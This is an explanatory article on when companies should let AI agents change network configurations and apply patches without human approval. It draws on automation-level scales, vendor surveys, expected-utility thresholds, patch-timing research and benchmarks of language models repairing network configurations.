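# Letting AI systems change a corporate network: what must be in place before they act instead of advise

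## What changes when an AI system acts on a network instead of advising?

Companies use AI systems to help secure and maintain their computer networks. Most recent systems build on large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text and can read documentation, query monitoring tools and write commands. An *advisory system* recommends changes, which a person must approve or carry out. An *acting system* carries out changes without a person approving each one. Both may use the same model and produce the same plan. If that plan is wrong, an engineer can still reject an advisory system's recommendation, but an acting system will already have changed running equipment by the time anyone reviews it.

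### Networks, configurations and patches

A corporate network consists of the machines that people and programs use, mainly laptops, desktops and servers, and the equipment that connects them. Switches link the machines within a building or data centre. Routers pass traffic between separate networks, including the internet, and firewalls let some traffic through and block the rest. Each device has a configuration, the settings that control how it behaves. A configuration change is an edit to those settings, often only a line or two long.

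A short edit to a network's configuration can have wide effects. In *Why Network Leaders Aren't Ready to Hand the Keys to AI Agents*, Lefner writes that errors such as a firewall rule with the wrong scope, or a list of permitted traffic on the wrong port of a device, can spread across an organisation in minutes.

Manufacturers also use different configuration languages. In *An LLM-based Agentic Framework for Accessible Network Control*, Lin, Zhou and Yu (2025) compare how Juniper and Cisco equipment expresses an instruction to send traffic over links labelled "red" and avoid links labelled "blue". Juniper's language uses colour names and the words "include" and "exclude", while Cisco's encodes the labels as bits in a number. Juniper's version also accepts a link that has any of the included colours, whereas Cisco's requires all of them, so a translation that looks faithful can send traffic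 a different way. Lin and colleagues also estimate that a simple switch has more than 150 settings and a modest network of eight switches has more than 1,000.

A patch changes software, usually to repair a flaw. *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2022), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes the usual process. The company keeps an inventory of its machines and their software. When a patch appears, staff judge how urgent it is, obtain it, confirm that it is authentic and often test it. They agree on a date with the people who depend on the affected systems, commonly in a maintenance window, when an interruption is acceptable. Then they install the patch, restart whatever needs restarting, check that the patch has taken effect and keep checking that it stays in place. If something breaks, they may have to uninstall the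 patch or restore the machine from a backup.

Patching and configuration overlap. Souppaya and Scarfone warn that installing a patch can alter existing security settings, and so create a new vulnerability while fixing the old one. They also describe a trade-off that companies have argued over for decades. Deploying a patch quickly gives attackers less time to exploit the flaw but leaves less time for testing, and testing can miss problems anyway.

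Souppaya and Scarfone hold that no organisation can keep up with patching without automation, and ordinary deployment tools already install patches on thousands of machines at a time. Those tools follow instructions that a person has written. An AI system that acts on the network also decides which machines to patch, in what order and at what hour, and whether a test result is good enough to continue.

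### One patch, two systems

Suppose a company has 5,000 machines behind 40 routers, switches and firewalls, and a software manufacturer releases a critical patch for 3,000 of the machines. Some are office laptops, and others are servers that process orders and payroll. One firewall blocks the server from which the machines must download the patch, so the job also requires a configuration change.

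An advisory system reads the manufacturer's notice and the inventory, then lists the machines that need the patch. If the inventory is out of date, the list will be wrong. An engineer who knows the company may notice that a whole branch office is missing from it, but probably nobody will notice twelve missing laptops.

Next, the system works out how urgent the patch is and what might break. It may overlook that the order-processing software depends on an old component that the patch replaces. A test on a copy of the server could reveal this, and so could the person responsible for order processing, if they see the plan in time.

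It then recommends a schedule and drafts the new firewall rule. A reviewer who reads the rule closely can see whether it opens a path to far more than the download server. Finally, an engineer carries out the plan and can stop if the first few servers fail to restart. But the engineer can also mistype a command or pick the wrong group of machines, and all 3,000 machines remain open to attack while the plan waits for review. A fair comparison has to include these drawbacks of human involvement.

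A system that acts gathers information, analyzes it and plans just as an advising system does, and can make the same mistakes. But it sends its list straight to the deployment tool and its rule straight to the firewall. The person responsible for order processing doesn't see a plan first and so has no chance to object. Unless other software checks the change beforehand, the first sign of trouble comes after the change has taken effect, as an alarm from a monitoring program or a call from staff who cannot take orders.

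Some errors don't interrupt any service. The twelve forgotten laptops keep working normally without the patch, and a firewall rule that is too broad allows the intended download but also traffic it should block. Monitoring that only checks whether services are running will miss both errors. To find them, someone has to compare the result with an independent inventory or a list of the traffic the firewall should block.

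An acting system can also start on the patch immediately, even at night or during a holiday, which shortens the time attackers have. But it repeats a mistake just as quickly. Gartner (2026), a firm that advises companies on technology, warns that autonomous systems act "at a scale and speed that can outpace human oversight". An engineer patching servers in small groups may break five before stopping, while software sending one faulty instruction to every server won't pause partway unless someone has built in a pause.

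An AI system that acts needs to be more accurate than one that advises, because no person reviews its plans first. If a reviewer catches half of the bad plans, removing the reviewer doubles the number that reach the network. The system also needs to be more robust. An odd case in the inventory or a misleading line in a notice may lead to strange output, and equipment will execute a strange command where a person could have questioned a strange recommendation.

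### Between advising and acting

A company can specify what it has handed over to an AI system by using the four stages of automation that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens distinguished in 2000: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. A system can automate each stage to a different degree. In the patching example, both systems do all of the gathering and analysis. The advisory system also does most of the choosing, but a person makes the final decision. The acting system makes that decision itself and carries it out.

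Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 scale has ten levels. At level 1 the computer offers no help, and at level 10 it decides everything and ignores the human. The middle levels, applied here to the 3,000 machines, matter most for network changes.

| Design | Level | How the patch proceeds | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommend only | 4 | An engineer receives one plan and carries it out | Nothing changes |
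| Approve each change | 5 | The system carries out the plan once an engineer agrees | Nothing changes |
| Act unless vetoed | 6 | The system announces the plan, waits a fixed time, then starts | The patch goes ahead |
| Act and report | 7 | The system installs the patch, then informs an engineer | The patch is already in place |

AI systems move from advising to acting at level 6, where a change goes ahead unless a person vetoes it. If the engineer is asleep or overloaded, a patch that would have been delayed at level 5 or below now goes through. A veto period of one hour may be enough for a browser update but far too short for a firewall change that two specialists need to study. At level 7 a person can only repair a change after it has been made. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (2025) gives the common shorthand for these designs, in which a human "in the loop" approves a change, a human "on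 the loop" can veto it, and a human "off the loop" hears about it afterwards.

Levels 4 and 5 look alike to the engineer, who says yes or no in either case, but they differ in access. Gartner's own scheme has four levels (observe, advise, act with approval, act autonomously), and systems at its two lower levels can only read data. A system that acts with approval can write to the network, and a company then relies on the approval step to hold. Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, a survey of AI agents in network and IT operations, build this into their definition of autonomy. They describe each level *k* as a set of three things:

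$$A_k = (T_k^{\text{read}},\ T_k^{\text{write}},\ G_k)$$

Here $T_k^{\text{read}}$ stands for the tools the system may use to look things up, $T_k^{\text{write}}$ for the tools it may use to change things, and $G_k$ for the gates it cannot bypass, such as approvals and policy checks. The definition is useful because a company can check every item in it. It also separates permission to draft a change from permission to apply one. For the example company, that could mean letting the system write the new firewall rule into a change request but withholding the password needed to install the rule.

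A company can choose different levels for different types of work. Help Net Security's *Most pros have seen AI hallucinations in IT operations* reports that Ivanti, which sells IT management software, recommends letting AI apply routine patches and restart failed services on its own, but requiring human validation for system-wide configuration changes and emergency responses. It can be hard to tell which group a job belongs to. The job in the running example is a patch, but it is urgent, covers 3,000 machines and includes a firewall change.

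Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, objects that the ten-level scale puts human control and computer control at opposite ends of a single line, which makes every gain in automation look like a loss of human control. Shneiderman proposes treating them as two separate dimensions, citing cameras and elevators, which automate a great deal while their users still feel in charge. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected.

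The objection is persuasive for networks. Engineers who choose which machines an AI system can change and during what hours, and who can stop it at any moment, may have more real control than colleagues who approve two hundred recommendations a day. Gartner also warns that the quality of approvals can decline when reviewers are rushed or tired. The scale is useful for identifying when a person can intervene, but it is a poor measure of safety.

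### How widely companies let AI systems act

Most of the adoption figures come from companies that sell AI or network products, and they vary widely. Some of the higher ones are in *The Impact of Agentic AI on Network Operations* (2026), a survey of 1,396 people by Cisco, which makes network equipment. It reports that 51% of organisations using AI already have agentic AI (software that plans and takes several steps by itself) in production for network operations. It also reports that 80% are comfortable with high or full autonomy on production networks and that 24% endorse full autonomy with no human oversight. Yet it reports that all respondents want approval gates and override mechanisms, which is hard to reconcile with the 24%. The 51% would also include any agents that only read and summarise alarms, without changing the network.

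Extreme Networks, another equipment maker, reports a similar result in *State of AI for Networking 2026* (2026), with 79% of 200 technology executives saying they have deployed AI agents. *The End of the Human in the Loop*, an article on the same survey, adds that 60% of organisations keep a human in the loop and that 57% of IT leaders expect to remove humans from decisions within a year. Nispel (2026), who heads AI engineering at Extreme Networks, reports in *Balancing trust and control to unlock AI-powered networking* that 89% of leaders would trust agents to take specific, narrow network actions without oversight, but only 10% would allow fully autonomous decision-making. Measured support for "autonomy" could therefore fall almost anywhere between those two figures if the survey question doesn't name the action.

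For *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), the security vendor Darktrace asked security professionals what AI may do in their security operations centres, the teams that watch for attacks and respond to them. 14% said it can act independently, including making some repairs, 70% said it can act with human approval, and 13% said it only recommends. Independent action was reported by 18% of chief information security officers but only 9% of threat analysts, who work closer to the tools. Darktrace suspects that executives overestimate what their organisations have deployed, which would inflate the figures in any survey that asks only executives. Dynatrace, a vendor of monitoring software, reports that humans verify 69% of the decisions agentic AI makes.

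Analyst firms sell advice rather than network equipment, but their surveys mostly measure intentions. *10 insights on AI adoption in network operations* (TechTarget, 2026) summarises an April 2026 study by the research firm IDC, in which 46% of 516 respondents wanted tools that choose and execute actions and 41% wanted tools that only guide. Lefner cites a September 2025 Gartner survey in which 15% of 360 IT application leaders were considering, piloting or deploying fully autonomous agents. Actual use must have been lower, because that figure includes leaders who were only considering such agents.

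The best independent figure comes from the Network Automation Forum's 2025 survey of 681 people in 58 countries. Lefner reports that 1.52% of respondents, about ten people at most, had deployed fully autonomous remediation, meaning repair without a person, and another 4.56% had partly deployed it. Only 3.04% had AI with access to production network data and systems, while 44.68% had no current plans for AI. Grundemann (2025), who ran the survey, asked participants to pass the link on, so the sample was self-selected, and Lefner thinks it leans towards organisations that are keen on automation. Lefner is also chief product officer at Gluware, which sells network automation with a promise of validated, predictable changes and so has a commercial reason to call full autonomy premature. The responses date from 2025, so current use is probably higher.

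Between a few percent and about one in seven organisations appear to let AI change production systems without approval of each change. The upper figure comes from security teams, whose automatic responses are often narrower than a patch for 3,000 machines. Published research is at a similar stage. Bilal and colleagues reviewed 13 operational systems, eight of which could only read and analyse. The other five could draft changes or carry out limited ones, but four of them had been tested only in controlled settings. None of the 13 had been tested on the complete process of proposing a change, checking it independently, carrying it out and undoing it.

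## How accurate must a system be before acting beats asking?

A company can estimate how accurate an AI system must be before it should act without approval. To do this, the company needs rough estimates of the benefit of a right change, the harm from a wrong one, and how well its approvers can tell them apart. With plausible figures, a system already good enough to advise may have to cut its error rate about twentyfold before it should act alone. This reduction varies widely with the type of change and how long the company can wait for an answer.

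### The threshold for acting at all

The basic calculation comes from research on email. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that read a message as the user opened it and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. LookOut could open the calendar and fill in an appointment, ask the user first, or do nothing. Horvitz's rule was to choose the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

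Opening the calendar has a high value if the user wants to schedule something and a low value if not. As the probability that the user wants to schedule something rises, the expected utility of opening the calendar rises and the expected utility of doing nothing falls. On a graph, these utilities are straight lines that cross at a threshold probability. The program should act only above that threshold.

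The same reasoning works for network changes. Let $p$ be the probability that a proposed change is right, $B$ the benefit of a right change and $C$ the cost of a wrong one. Doing nothing counts as zero. Acting is then worth $pB - (1-p)C$ on average, which is positive when:

$$p > \frac{C}{B+C}$$

If a wrong change costs as much as a right one gains, a system that is right slightly more than half the time comes out ahead, but a wrong network change usually costs more. Suppose a right change is worth \$10,000 and a wrong one costs \$1,000,000 because it stops the company from processing orders for a day. Acting then beats doing nothing only if the system is right more than 99.01% of the time. At 97%, it would lose the company an average of \$20,300 per change.

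The benefit of acting is the improvement over what would have happened otherwise. If engineers would install the same patch by hand next week, the system adds one week of protection. If that week is worth only \$1,000, the threshold rises to 99.9%.

Horvitz also notes that the threshold depends on circumstances. An unwanted appointment window is more annoying to someone absorbed in other work, so LookOut's threshold for opening one should be higher then. It can be lower when the user is in a hurry and would be worse off without the help. A company could likewise set a higher threshold for changing its payroll servers on payday than for making the same change a week later.

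### Adding an approver

A program that can ask as well as act has two thresholds for the probability that the user wants the action. In Horvitz's scheme, it does nothing below the lower threshold, asks between the two, and acts above the upper one. A question usually bothers the user less than an unwanted action does, but asking first is slower when the user does want the action.

LookOut's users could be relied on for the right answer, because the question was about what they themselves wanted. An engineer who has to approve a firewall rule may not know whether the rule is right. The network version therefore needs two figures for the approver's judgement. Let $h$ be the share of wrong changes that the approver catches, and $r$ the share of right changes that the approver mistakenly rejects. Let $D$ be the cost of asking, which includes the approver's time and any harm from the delay. Asking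 is then worth:

$$p(1-r)B - (1-p)(1-h)C - D$$

Subtracting this from the value of acting leaves a short condition. Acting beats asking when:

$$(1-p)\,hC < D + prB$$

Acting beats asking when the damage an approver would prevent, on average, is less than the time and effort of asking plus the benefit of the good changes the approver would turn down.

To continue the example, suppose the approver catches 80% of wrong changes and rejects 5% of right ones, and asking costs \$1,000. These illustrative figures give the following average results per change.

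| Chance the change is right | Act without approval | Ask first | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | −\$91,000 | −\$12,450 | Do nothing |
| 97% | −\$20,300 | \$2,215 | Ask |
| 99.5% | \$4,950 | \$7,453 | Ask |
| 99.9% | \$8,990 | \$8,291 | Act |

A system that asks for approval becomes worth using at 95.9% accuracy, but letting it act without approval is better than asking only above 99.81%. An advisory system can be wrong about once in 25 changes and still be useful, while an acting system can be wrong only about once in 530. For the same network, changes and costs, the tolerable error rate is about 22-fold lower when the system acts without approval.

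A pilot project can mislead a company when the system's accuracy is between 99.01% and 99.81%. In that range, letting the system act makes money, so a company that compares results before and after the pilot will call it a success, even though it would have made more by keeping the approver. A fair pilot has to compare acting with asking, and it must include enough changes for errors this rare to show up.

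### When asking stops being worthwhile

The thresholds respond very differently to the five quantities. The table below changes one at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| What changes | Asking is best above | Acting alone is best above |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original example) | 95.9% | 99.81% |
| A wrong change costs \$10,000 | 26.1% | 82.4% |
| A wrong change costs \$10,000,000 | 99.58% | 99.98% |
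| The approver catches 95% of wrong changes | 85.7% | 99.84% |
| The approver catches 10% of wrong changes | Never | 99.01% |
| The approver rejects 30% of right changes | 97.1% | 99.50% |
| Asking costs \$100 | 95.5% | 99.93% |
| Asking costs \$8,000 | Never | 99.01% |

The accuracy a system needs depends most on what a wrong change would cost. If a failed browser update costs only \$10,000 because staff can quickly reinstall the old version, a system that is right five times in six can install such updates without asking. If a mistake could cost \$10,000,000, the system can act alone only if it is wrong no more than about once in 5,000 times. A company therefore has to set a separate accuracy threshold for each class of change (a group of similar changes that it permits or forbids together), rather than one for the whole network.

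Horvitz also suggests that a system that is uncertain do less, but do it correctly. When LookOut could not work out the hour of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the right week and left the rest to the user. Similarly, a system could install a patch only on the machines whose software it has identified with certainty and leave the others for an engineer. This reduces the possible damage, so the system does not need to be as accurate before it acts.

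A better approver barely changes how accurate a system must be to act without asking. Raising the approver's catch rate from 80% to 95% moves that threshold only from 99.81% to 99.84%. But it lowers the accuracy needed to give advice by ten percentage points, because a better approver can make good use of a much weaker system.

With a poor approver, asking stops being worthwhile at any accuracy. Setting the values of acting, asking and doing nothing equal to one another shows where this happens. Asking is worth considering only if:

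$$h - r > \frac{D}{B} + \frac{D}{C}$$

In the original example the right side is about 0.10, so an approver who rejects 5% of the good changes must catch at least 15% of the bad ones to be worth consulting. Someone who approves everything costs \$1,000 per review and prevents nothing. Removing that person would save money, but it wouldn't make the system safer to use, since it would still have to be right 99.01% of the time to beat doing nothing.

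Much of the disagreement about human approval is about $h$, the share of errors that approvers catch. People who want to keep approval tend to imagine a careful specialist with time to read the change, while those who want to drop it tend to imagine someone clicking through a queue. Both can be right about the company they have in mind, so settling the question requires measuring how many errors approvers actually catch.

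### Long jobs, large fleets and misplaced confidence

The formula treats a change as one decision with a known chance of being right, but a real job contains many decisions. If patching the 3,000 machines in the earlier example takes twenty steps and each is right 99% of the time, the chance that all twenty are right is $0.99^{20}$, or 82%. To reach 99.81% for the whole job, each step would have to be right about 99.99% of the time.

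This arithmetic assumes that errors are independent and that the system never notices them, and both assumptions can fail. Errors often cluster. A system that has misread the inventory may get five later steps wrong for that one reason, so a given number of wrong steps spoils fewer jobs. With 99% accuracy at each step, the chance of a flawless job could be anywhere from 80% to 99%, depending on how the errors cluster. A system may also catch its own errors. If it corrects half of them before they do harm, the figure for independent errors rises from 82% to 90%. Measured error rates for current agents are therefore more informative when they come from tests of whole jobs than from tests of single steps.

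The number of machines that one mistake can break also matters. Imagine two systems that each make a mistake 0.1% of the time. The first decides separately for each of 3,000 machines and breaks three of them in a typical rollout. The second makes one decision for all 3,000, so it breaks every machine in one rollout out of 1,000 and none in the rest. Both break an average of three machines per rollout, but the second system's failures are much harder to repair. A help desk can fix three laptops in a morning. If 3,000 machines fail together, there may be nobody free to repair them and no working computer to do it from. The cost of such a failure grows faster than the number of machines, so multiplying the cost of one broken laptop by 3,000 gives too low a value for $C$.

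The cost of asking barely grows with the size of the change, because an engineer can approve a change to 3,000 machines almost as quickly as a change to one. If the benefit and the damage in the original example both become ten times larger while asking still costs \$1,000, the accuracy required for acting alone rises from 99.81% to 99.93%. If both become ten times smaller, asking is never worth the money. Companies therefore have good reason to let a system make many small changes alone but require it to ask about large ones, even if it is equally accurate at both.

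The expected loss is also the same for a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing \$1,000,000 as for a certain loss of \$1,000. A large bank might accept treating the two as equal, but a small company that could not survive the larger loss should set a stricter threshold than the formula gives.

The calculation depends most on $p$, which nobody can observe for a single change. It can be estimated from the system's own confidence. LookOut took its probability from a statistical classifier, which Horvitz initially trained on about 1,000 messages sorted into relevant and irrelevant ones. A language model can write that it is 99.9% sure, but nothing guarantees that 999 out of 1,000 such changes are right. A system whose stated confidence matches its actual success rate is called calibrated.

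A small amount of overconfidence that a company would hardly notice in a system that only advises can wipe out the whole benefit of letting a system act. Suppose that a system reports 99.9% confidence but is right only 99% of the time. A company that lets it act expects to gain \$8,990 per change but loses \$100 on average. If the company asks an approver instead, it expects \$8,291 and gets \$6,405, so asking is still worthwhile.

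An overall success rate is not a safe basis for deciding whether a system can act alone, because it mixes easy changes with hard ones. Suppose 95% of a company's changes are routine, and the system gets 99.9% of those right but only 95% of the unusual ones. Its overall accuracy is about 99.7%, too low to act alone in the original example. Letting it act on everything would gain an average of \$6,516 per change, and asking about everything would gain \$7,777. Letting it act on the routine changes and leaving the unusual ones alone would gain about \$8,540. That result depends on telling the two groups apart beforehand, and a rule based on the type of machine or setting is easier to check than the system's own classification of a change as routine. Showing that a system is right 99.9% of the time also takes a great many trials.

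### When to install a patch

For security patches, the cost of asking depends on how long approval takes, rather than being the fixed sum assumed so far. Administrators faced this problem long before AI systems could apply patches. The standard early treatment is *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime* (Beattie, Arnold and colleagues, 2002), which weighs the risk of installing a faulty patch against the risk of an attack on an unpatched machine.

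The two risks move in opposite directions. A patch is either faulty or sound on the day of its release, but nobody knows which until other people have installed it and reported their problems. The chance of installing a bad patch unknowingly, $p_{\text{fail}}(t)$, therefore falls with the time $t$ since release. The chance of a break-in, $p_{\text{breach}}(t)$, rises as more attackers learn of the flaw and obtain tools to exploit it. Beattie and colleagues advise patching at the first moment when:

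$$p_{\text{fail}}(t)\,e_{\text{p.recover}} + e_{\text{patch}} \le p_{\text{breach}}(t)\,e_{\text{breach}}$$

Here $e_{\text{p.recover}}$ is the expense of recovering from a bad patch, $e_{\text{patch}}$ is the expense of installing it, and $e_{\text{breach}}$ is the expense of recovering from a break-in. Automation brings $e_{\text{patch}}$ close to zero, so the decision depends on comparing the two probabilities, adjusted for how much more expensive a break-in is than a bad patch.

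To estimate the first probability, Beattie and colleagues examined 136 entries from 1999 to 2001 in a public catalogue of security flaws. Manufacturers had issued patches for 112 of them, and later revised or withdrew 20 of those patches, or 18%. Three of the revised patches were also faulty. Manufacturers took a median of 17.5 days to announce a problem with a patch, and in one case took 500. New reports of faults became rarer after about 10 days and again after about 30, so Beattie and colleagues recommend patching at one of those two points.

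Beattie and colleagues based their recommendation of 10 and 30 days on only half of the model, the record of faulty patches. They had no usable figures for the other half, the chance of a break-in, which varies from company to company. The patch record was also small and rough. They counted one Microsoft patch as bad for six months, although it caused no trouble until a larger update conflicted with it four months after release. There could also be errors in the other direction, because the catalogue could easily miss a revision. They acknowledged these problems, and that delay works only if others don't delay. If every company waited 30 days, few would have found the faults by then.

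The paper also presents the point where the two risks cross as the point of lowest total risk, but the sum of a falling curve and a rising curve isn't generally lowest where they cross. A sounder rule is to wait another day if the faults likely to come to light that day would have done more harm than the attacks likely to arrive.

In the old figures, half of the 20 faults became known within 17.5 days, so each day of waiting in that period revealed faults in about 0.5% of all patches. By this rule, if a break-in costs ten times as much as a bad patch, waiting stops being worthwhile once the daily chance of a break-in exceeds about 0.05%, or one in 2,000. The true threshold is probably lower, because many revised patches would not have harmed a given company.

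Ioannidis, Pym and Williams later built a richer model for large organisations. It treats each new patch as a shock to both the secrecy of a company's data and the availability of its systems. It allows separate timing for office machines and the network, which suits a company whose laptops and firewalls face different risks. Like the earlier model, it requires an estimate of how quickly attacks arrive.

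### How soon attacks begin

Attacks now begin much sooner than the ten-day and thirty-day recommendations assumed. CrowdSec's *What 500,000 servers saw* (2026) covers 332 flaws that attackers exploited between late 2024 and mid-2026. The first attack came within a day of publication for 36% of them, within a week for about 63%, and within 30 days for about 85%. CrowdSec sells protection against such attacks, but its data come from working servers rather than from decoys set up to attract attackers.

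Other security companies report similar speeds. Rapid7 found that 71% of exploitation starts within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). For high-severity flaws, its average was three days or less (Townsend, 2026, *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3*). Among the flaws with published demonstration code that CrowdStrike saw under attack, attackers struck 91% within 48 hours, and the fastest attackers needed 35 minutes (Cerrudo, 2026, *Hackers Exploit Flaws Within 35 Minutes, CrowdStrike Finds*).

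Mandiant, Google's incident response business, estimates that the average time to exploitation in 2025 was minus seven days, meaning that attacks began on average a week before the patch existed (Kutscher, 2026, *M-Trends 2026*). Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives earlier values of 63 days in 2018 and minus one day in 2024. Patching faster cannot prevent an attack that comes before the patch, but it can still protect companies that the first attackers passed over. For example, at least two groups exploited flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint software before the patches came out, and three more did so afterwards.

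AI is helping to shorten the interval. In November 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described an AI framework that attackers had used to turn security patches into working attacks with no person in the loop. It was the first such case the group had found. Two months earlier, the group had reported seeing no fully autonomous attack operations against real targets. *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) adds that the attackers' server held data taken from victims, apparently mostly French media, entertainment and education sites.

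The same coverage shows how little time a company may have to respond. In late August 2026, attackers exploited two flaws in PaperCut's print management servers before the public knew of them. Security researchers used language models to produce working attacks within a day of disclosure. Four days after disclosure, a campaign that probably also relied on language models reached hundreds of organisations. In one of them, the intruders gained administrator control of the network within minutes.

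These speeds don't apply to every patch, because they describe flaws that attackers exploited, and most flaws are never exploited. Greig (2026), in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*, reports that Google counted 141 flaws that were both disclosed and exploited in the first eight months of 2026, already more than the 127 in all of 2025. July and August brought more than 20,000 new disclosures, so fewer than 1% of the disclosed flaws had known attacks. AI also isn't behind most break-ins yet. Rapid7 found signs of it in 8% of the incidents it tracked in the third quarter of 2026, and Kutscher attributes the vast majority of successful intrusions in 2025 to ordinary human and organisational failures.

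The average flaw therefore poses a daily risk well below one in 2,000, and a company can wait to see whether its patch causes trouble. The risk may be far above one in 2,000 for a flaw in an internet-facing server that attackers are already exploiting elsewhere, and a fixed ten-day delay is hard to defend in that case.

### How urgency changes the threshold

In the earlier formula, an urgent patch has a larger benefit because it prevents a likely attack, but it loses part of that benefit while it waits for approval. Suppose a right patch is worth \$100,000, a wrong one still costs \$1,000,000, and the approver is as good as before. If approval comes within the hour and costs only the usual \$1,000, acting beats asking when the system is more than about 99.3% accurate. If the patch waits overnight and loses a tenth of its benefit, the threshold falls to about 98%. If the delay halves the benefit,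 the threshold is about 93%, and the tolerable error rate is nine times what it was with prompt approval.

A company might therefore reasonably require approval for a change at 10 a.m. but let the system make the same change at midnight if nobody is available to approve it. It could also pay an engineer to be on call. With \$10,000 at stake in one night, that may be cheaper, and it keeps the benefit of a second opinion.

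Some defensive actions are needed sooner than even an on-call engineer can reliably approve them. Criminal groups that break into a network often hand their access to a second group, which does the damage. Kutscher reports that the median time before this handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Waiting to disconnect a laptop that seems infected can therefore do serious harm, while disconnecting it is easy to reverse if the alarm was false. Both reasons favour letting a system do it without approval, but neither automatically applies to a new rule on the company's main firewall.

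For most patches, approval is a small part of the delay. The credit rating agency Moody's found that flaws with known attacks take a median of 87 days to patch (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds*). Companies spend most of that time on preparation, such as testing and scheduling. An AI system that completed the preparation in an hour, then waited another hour for approval, would save nearly as much time as one that never asked. Fast attacks are therefore a stronger reason to automate the preparation than to remove the approver.

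Installing a patch early also makes the change more likely to be wrong. If 2% of new patches contain a serious fault, a system that always chooses the right machines and commands will still be wrong in 2% of the changes it makes on the day of release. In the urgent example, that error rate would make acting worse than asking for prompt approval if the approver caught the usual 80% of errors. But an approver is no more likely than the AI system to recognise a fault that nobody has reported yet, so $h$ is close to zero for these errors and asking adds only delay. A test on a copy of the server, or a trial on a few machines, is much more likely to find the fault.

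## How reliable are current AI agents at changing networks?

In the worked example, an acting system had to be right more than 99.8% of the time to do better than one that asks for approval. AI systems fell far short of that when researchers tested them on network jobs in 2026. In the larger tests, the best systems fully completed about 25% to 85% of the jobs. The researchers chose hard jobs, and developers have since released stronger models, so a current system should do better on a routine browser update. The tests are most useful for showing how agents fail.

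### Repairing a broken network

In *Benchmarking LLM-Driven Network Configuration Repair*, Protogeros, Asadli and colleagues (2026) built CORNETTO, a set of 231 broken networks for AI models to repair. They took the layouts of real networks with 20 to 754 devices, generated a working configuration for each and inserted one to eight faults. The 27 types of fault include mismatched addresses, missing routes and a rule that blocks all traffic. Each model received a map of the network, its configuration and a list of what had stopped working. It had one attempt to name the faulty routers, explain the faults and write edits to repair them.

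A verifier, a program that computes from the configurations how a network would behave, scored the edits against a list of required behaviours. A typical requirement is that traffic from one router must, or must not, be able to reach a given destination. Others specify a router that the traffic must pass through or the number of paths it must spread over. The average network had about 12,700 required behaviours and 16,100 lines of configuration.

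The inserted faults changed only 0.44% of the lines on average, but they broke 6.8% of the required behaviours, and 49.8% in the worst scenario. The damage is so much larger than the edit because routers get routes from one another. If the router that passes outside routes to the internal network stops doing so, the internal routers can lose their routes to outside networks even though their own configurations are correct. A single line can also cancel many others on the same device, because devices apply traffic rules in order and a "deny everything" line at the top overrides every permission below it. An AI system's edits can have the same effects, so the number of lines it changes is a poor measure of the risk.

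Protogeros and colleagues use two main scores. Let $F$ be the number of broken behaviours that the edits repair, $U$ the number that stay broken, and $R$ the number of regressions, meaning behaviours that worked before the edits and no longer work after them. The scores are:

$$\text{fix score} = \frac{F}{F+U+R} \qquad\qquad \text{regression score} = \frac{R}{F+U+R}$$

Suppose a network has 100 broken behaviours, and a model repairs 60 of them but breaks 10 others. Its fix score is 60/110, or 55%, and its regression score is 10/110, or 9%. The regression score compares new failures with the original ones, so it doesn't mean that 9% of everything that worked is now broken. The average scenario began with about 1,500 broken behaviours, and in a network with that many, a regression score of 8.6% means about 140 new failures.

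The table shows the six models with the highest fix scores. A scenario counts as solved only if the model repaired everything and broke nothing.

| Model | Fix score | Regression score | Scenarios solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 57.8% | 8.6% | 25.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 55.4% | 11.3% | 24.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 47.2% | 13.9% | 18.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 45.4% | 5.3% | 22.9% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 44.2% | 3.5% | 24.3% |
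| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 37.2% | 5.4% | 17.3% |

GPT-5.2 repaired the most, but Claude 4.5 Opus solved almost as many scenarios with less than half the regression score. An engineer who reviews every edit might prefer GPT-5.2's suggestions because they contain more useful repairs, but Claude 4.5 Opus would have been the safer of the two for a system that applies its own edits. The weakest models in the test, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-OSS-20B, broke slightly more than they repaired.

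Models scored lower on larger networks. They also scored lower on networks with several faults, because they often stopped after repairing only some of them. Giving a model only the faulty files usually made its repairs worse, even though this removed thousands of irrelevant lines. A setting on one router may look wrong only when compared with a neighbouring router's settings.

### Letting an agent check its own edits

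A single attempt without tools is a severe test, since engineers look around a network and check their work as they go. Asadli, Hoffman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic Configuration Repair for Computer Networks*, gave four models tools for doing the same on CORNETTO's 231 scenarios. Their agents could open configuration files, make edits, undo them and submit the result, all within 30 steps. In some runs the agents could also call the verifier before submitting. The results for GPT-5 mini, a small and cheap model, were:

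| Set-up | Fix score | Regression score |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt, no tools | 33.9% | 13.3% |
| Agent without the verifier | 45.2% | 4.4% |
| Agent with the verifier | 40.8% | 1.3% |
| Agent with the verifier and all files supplied at the start | 49.1% | 1.3% |

With the verifier, the agent broke much less but also repaired less. Asadli and colleagues suggest that the extra checks made it more cautious. An advisory system may do better without the verifier, because a reviewer could reject some of the harmful edits and keep the additional repairs. An acting system has no such reviewer, and any regression it causes is a new failure that staff have to discover, whereas they usually already know about the faults it leaves alone. On these averages, the verifier is worth using if breaking something that works does at least twice as much harm as repairing something broken does good.

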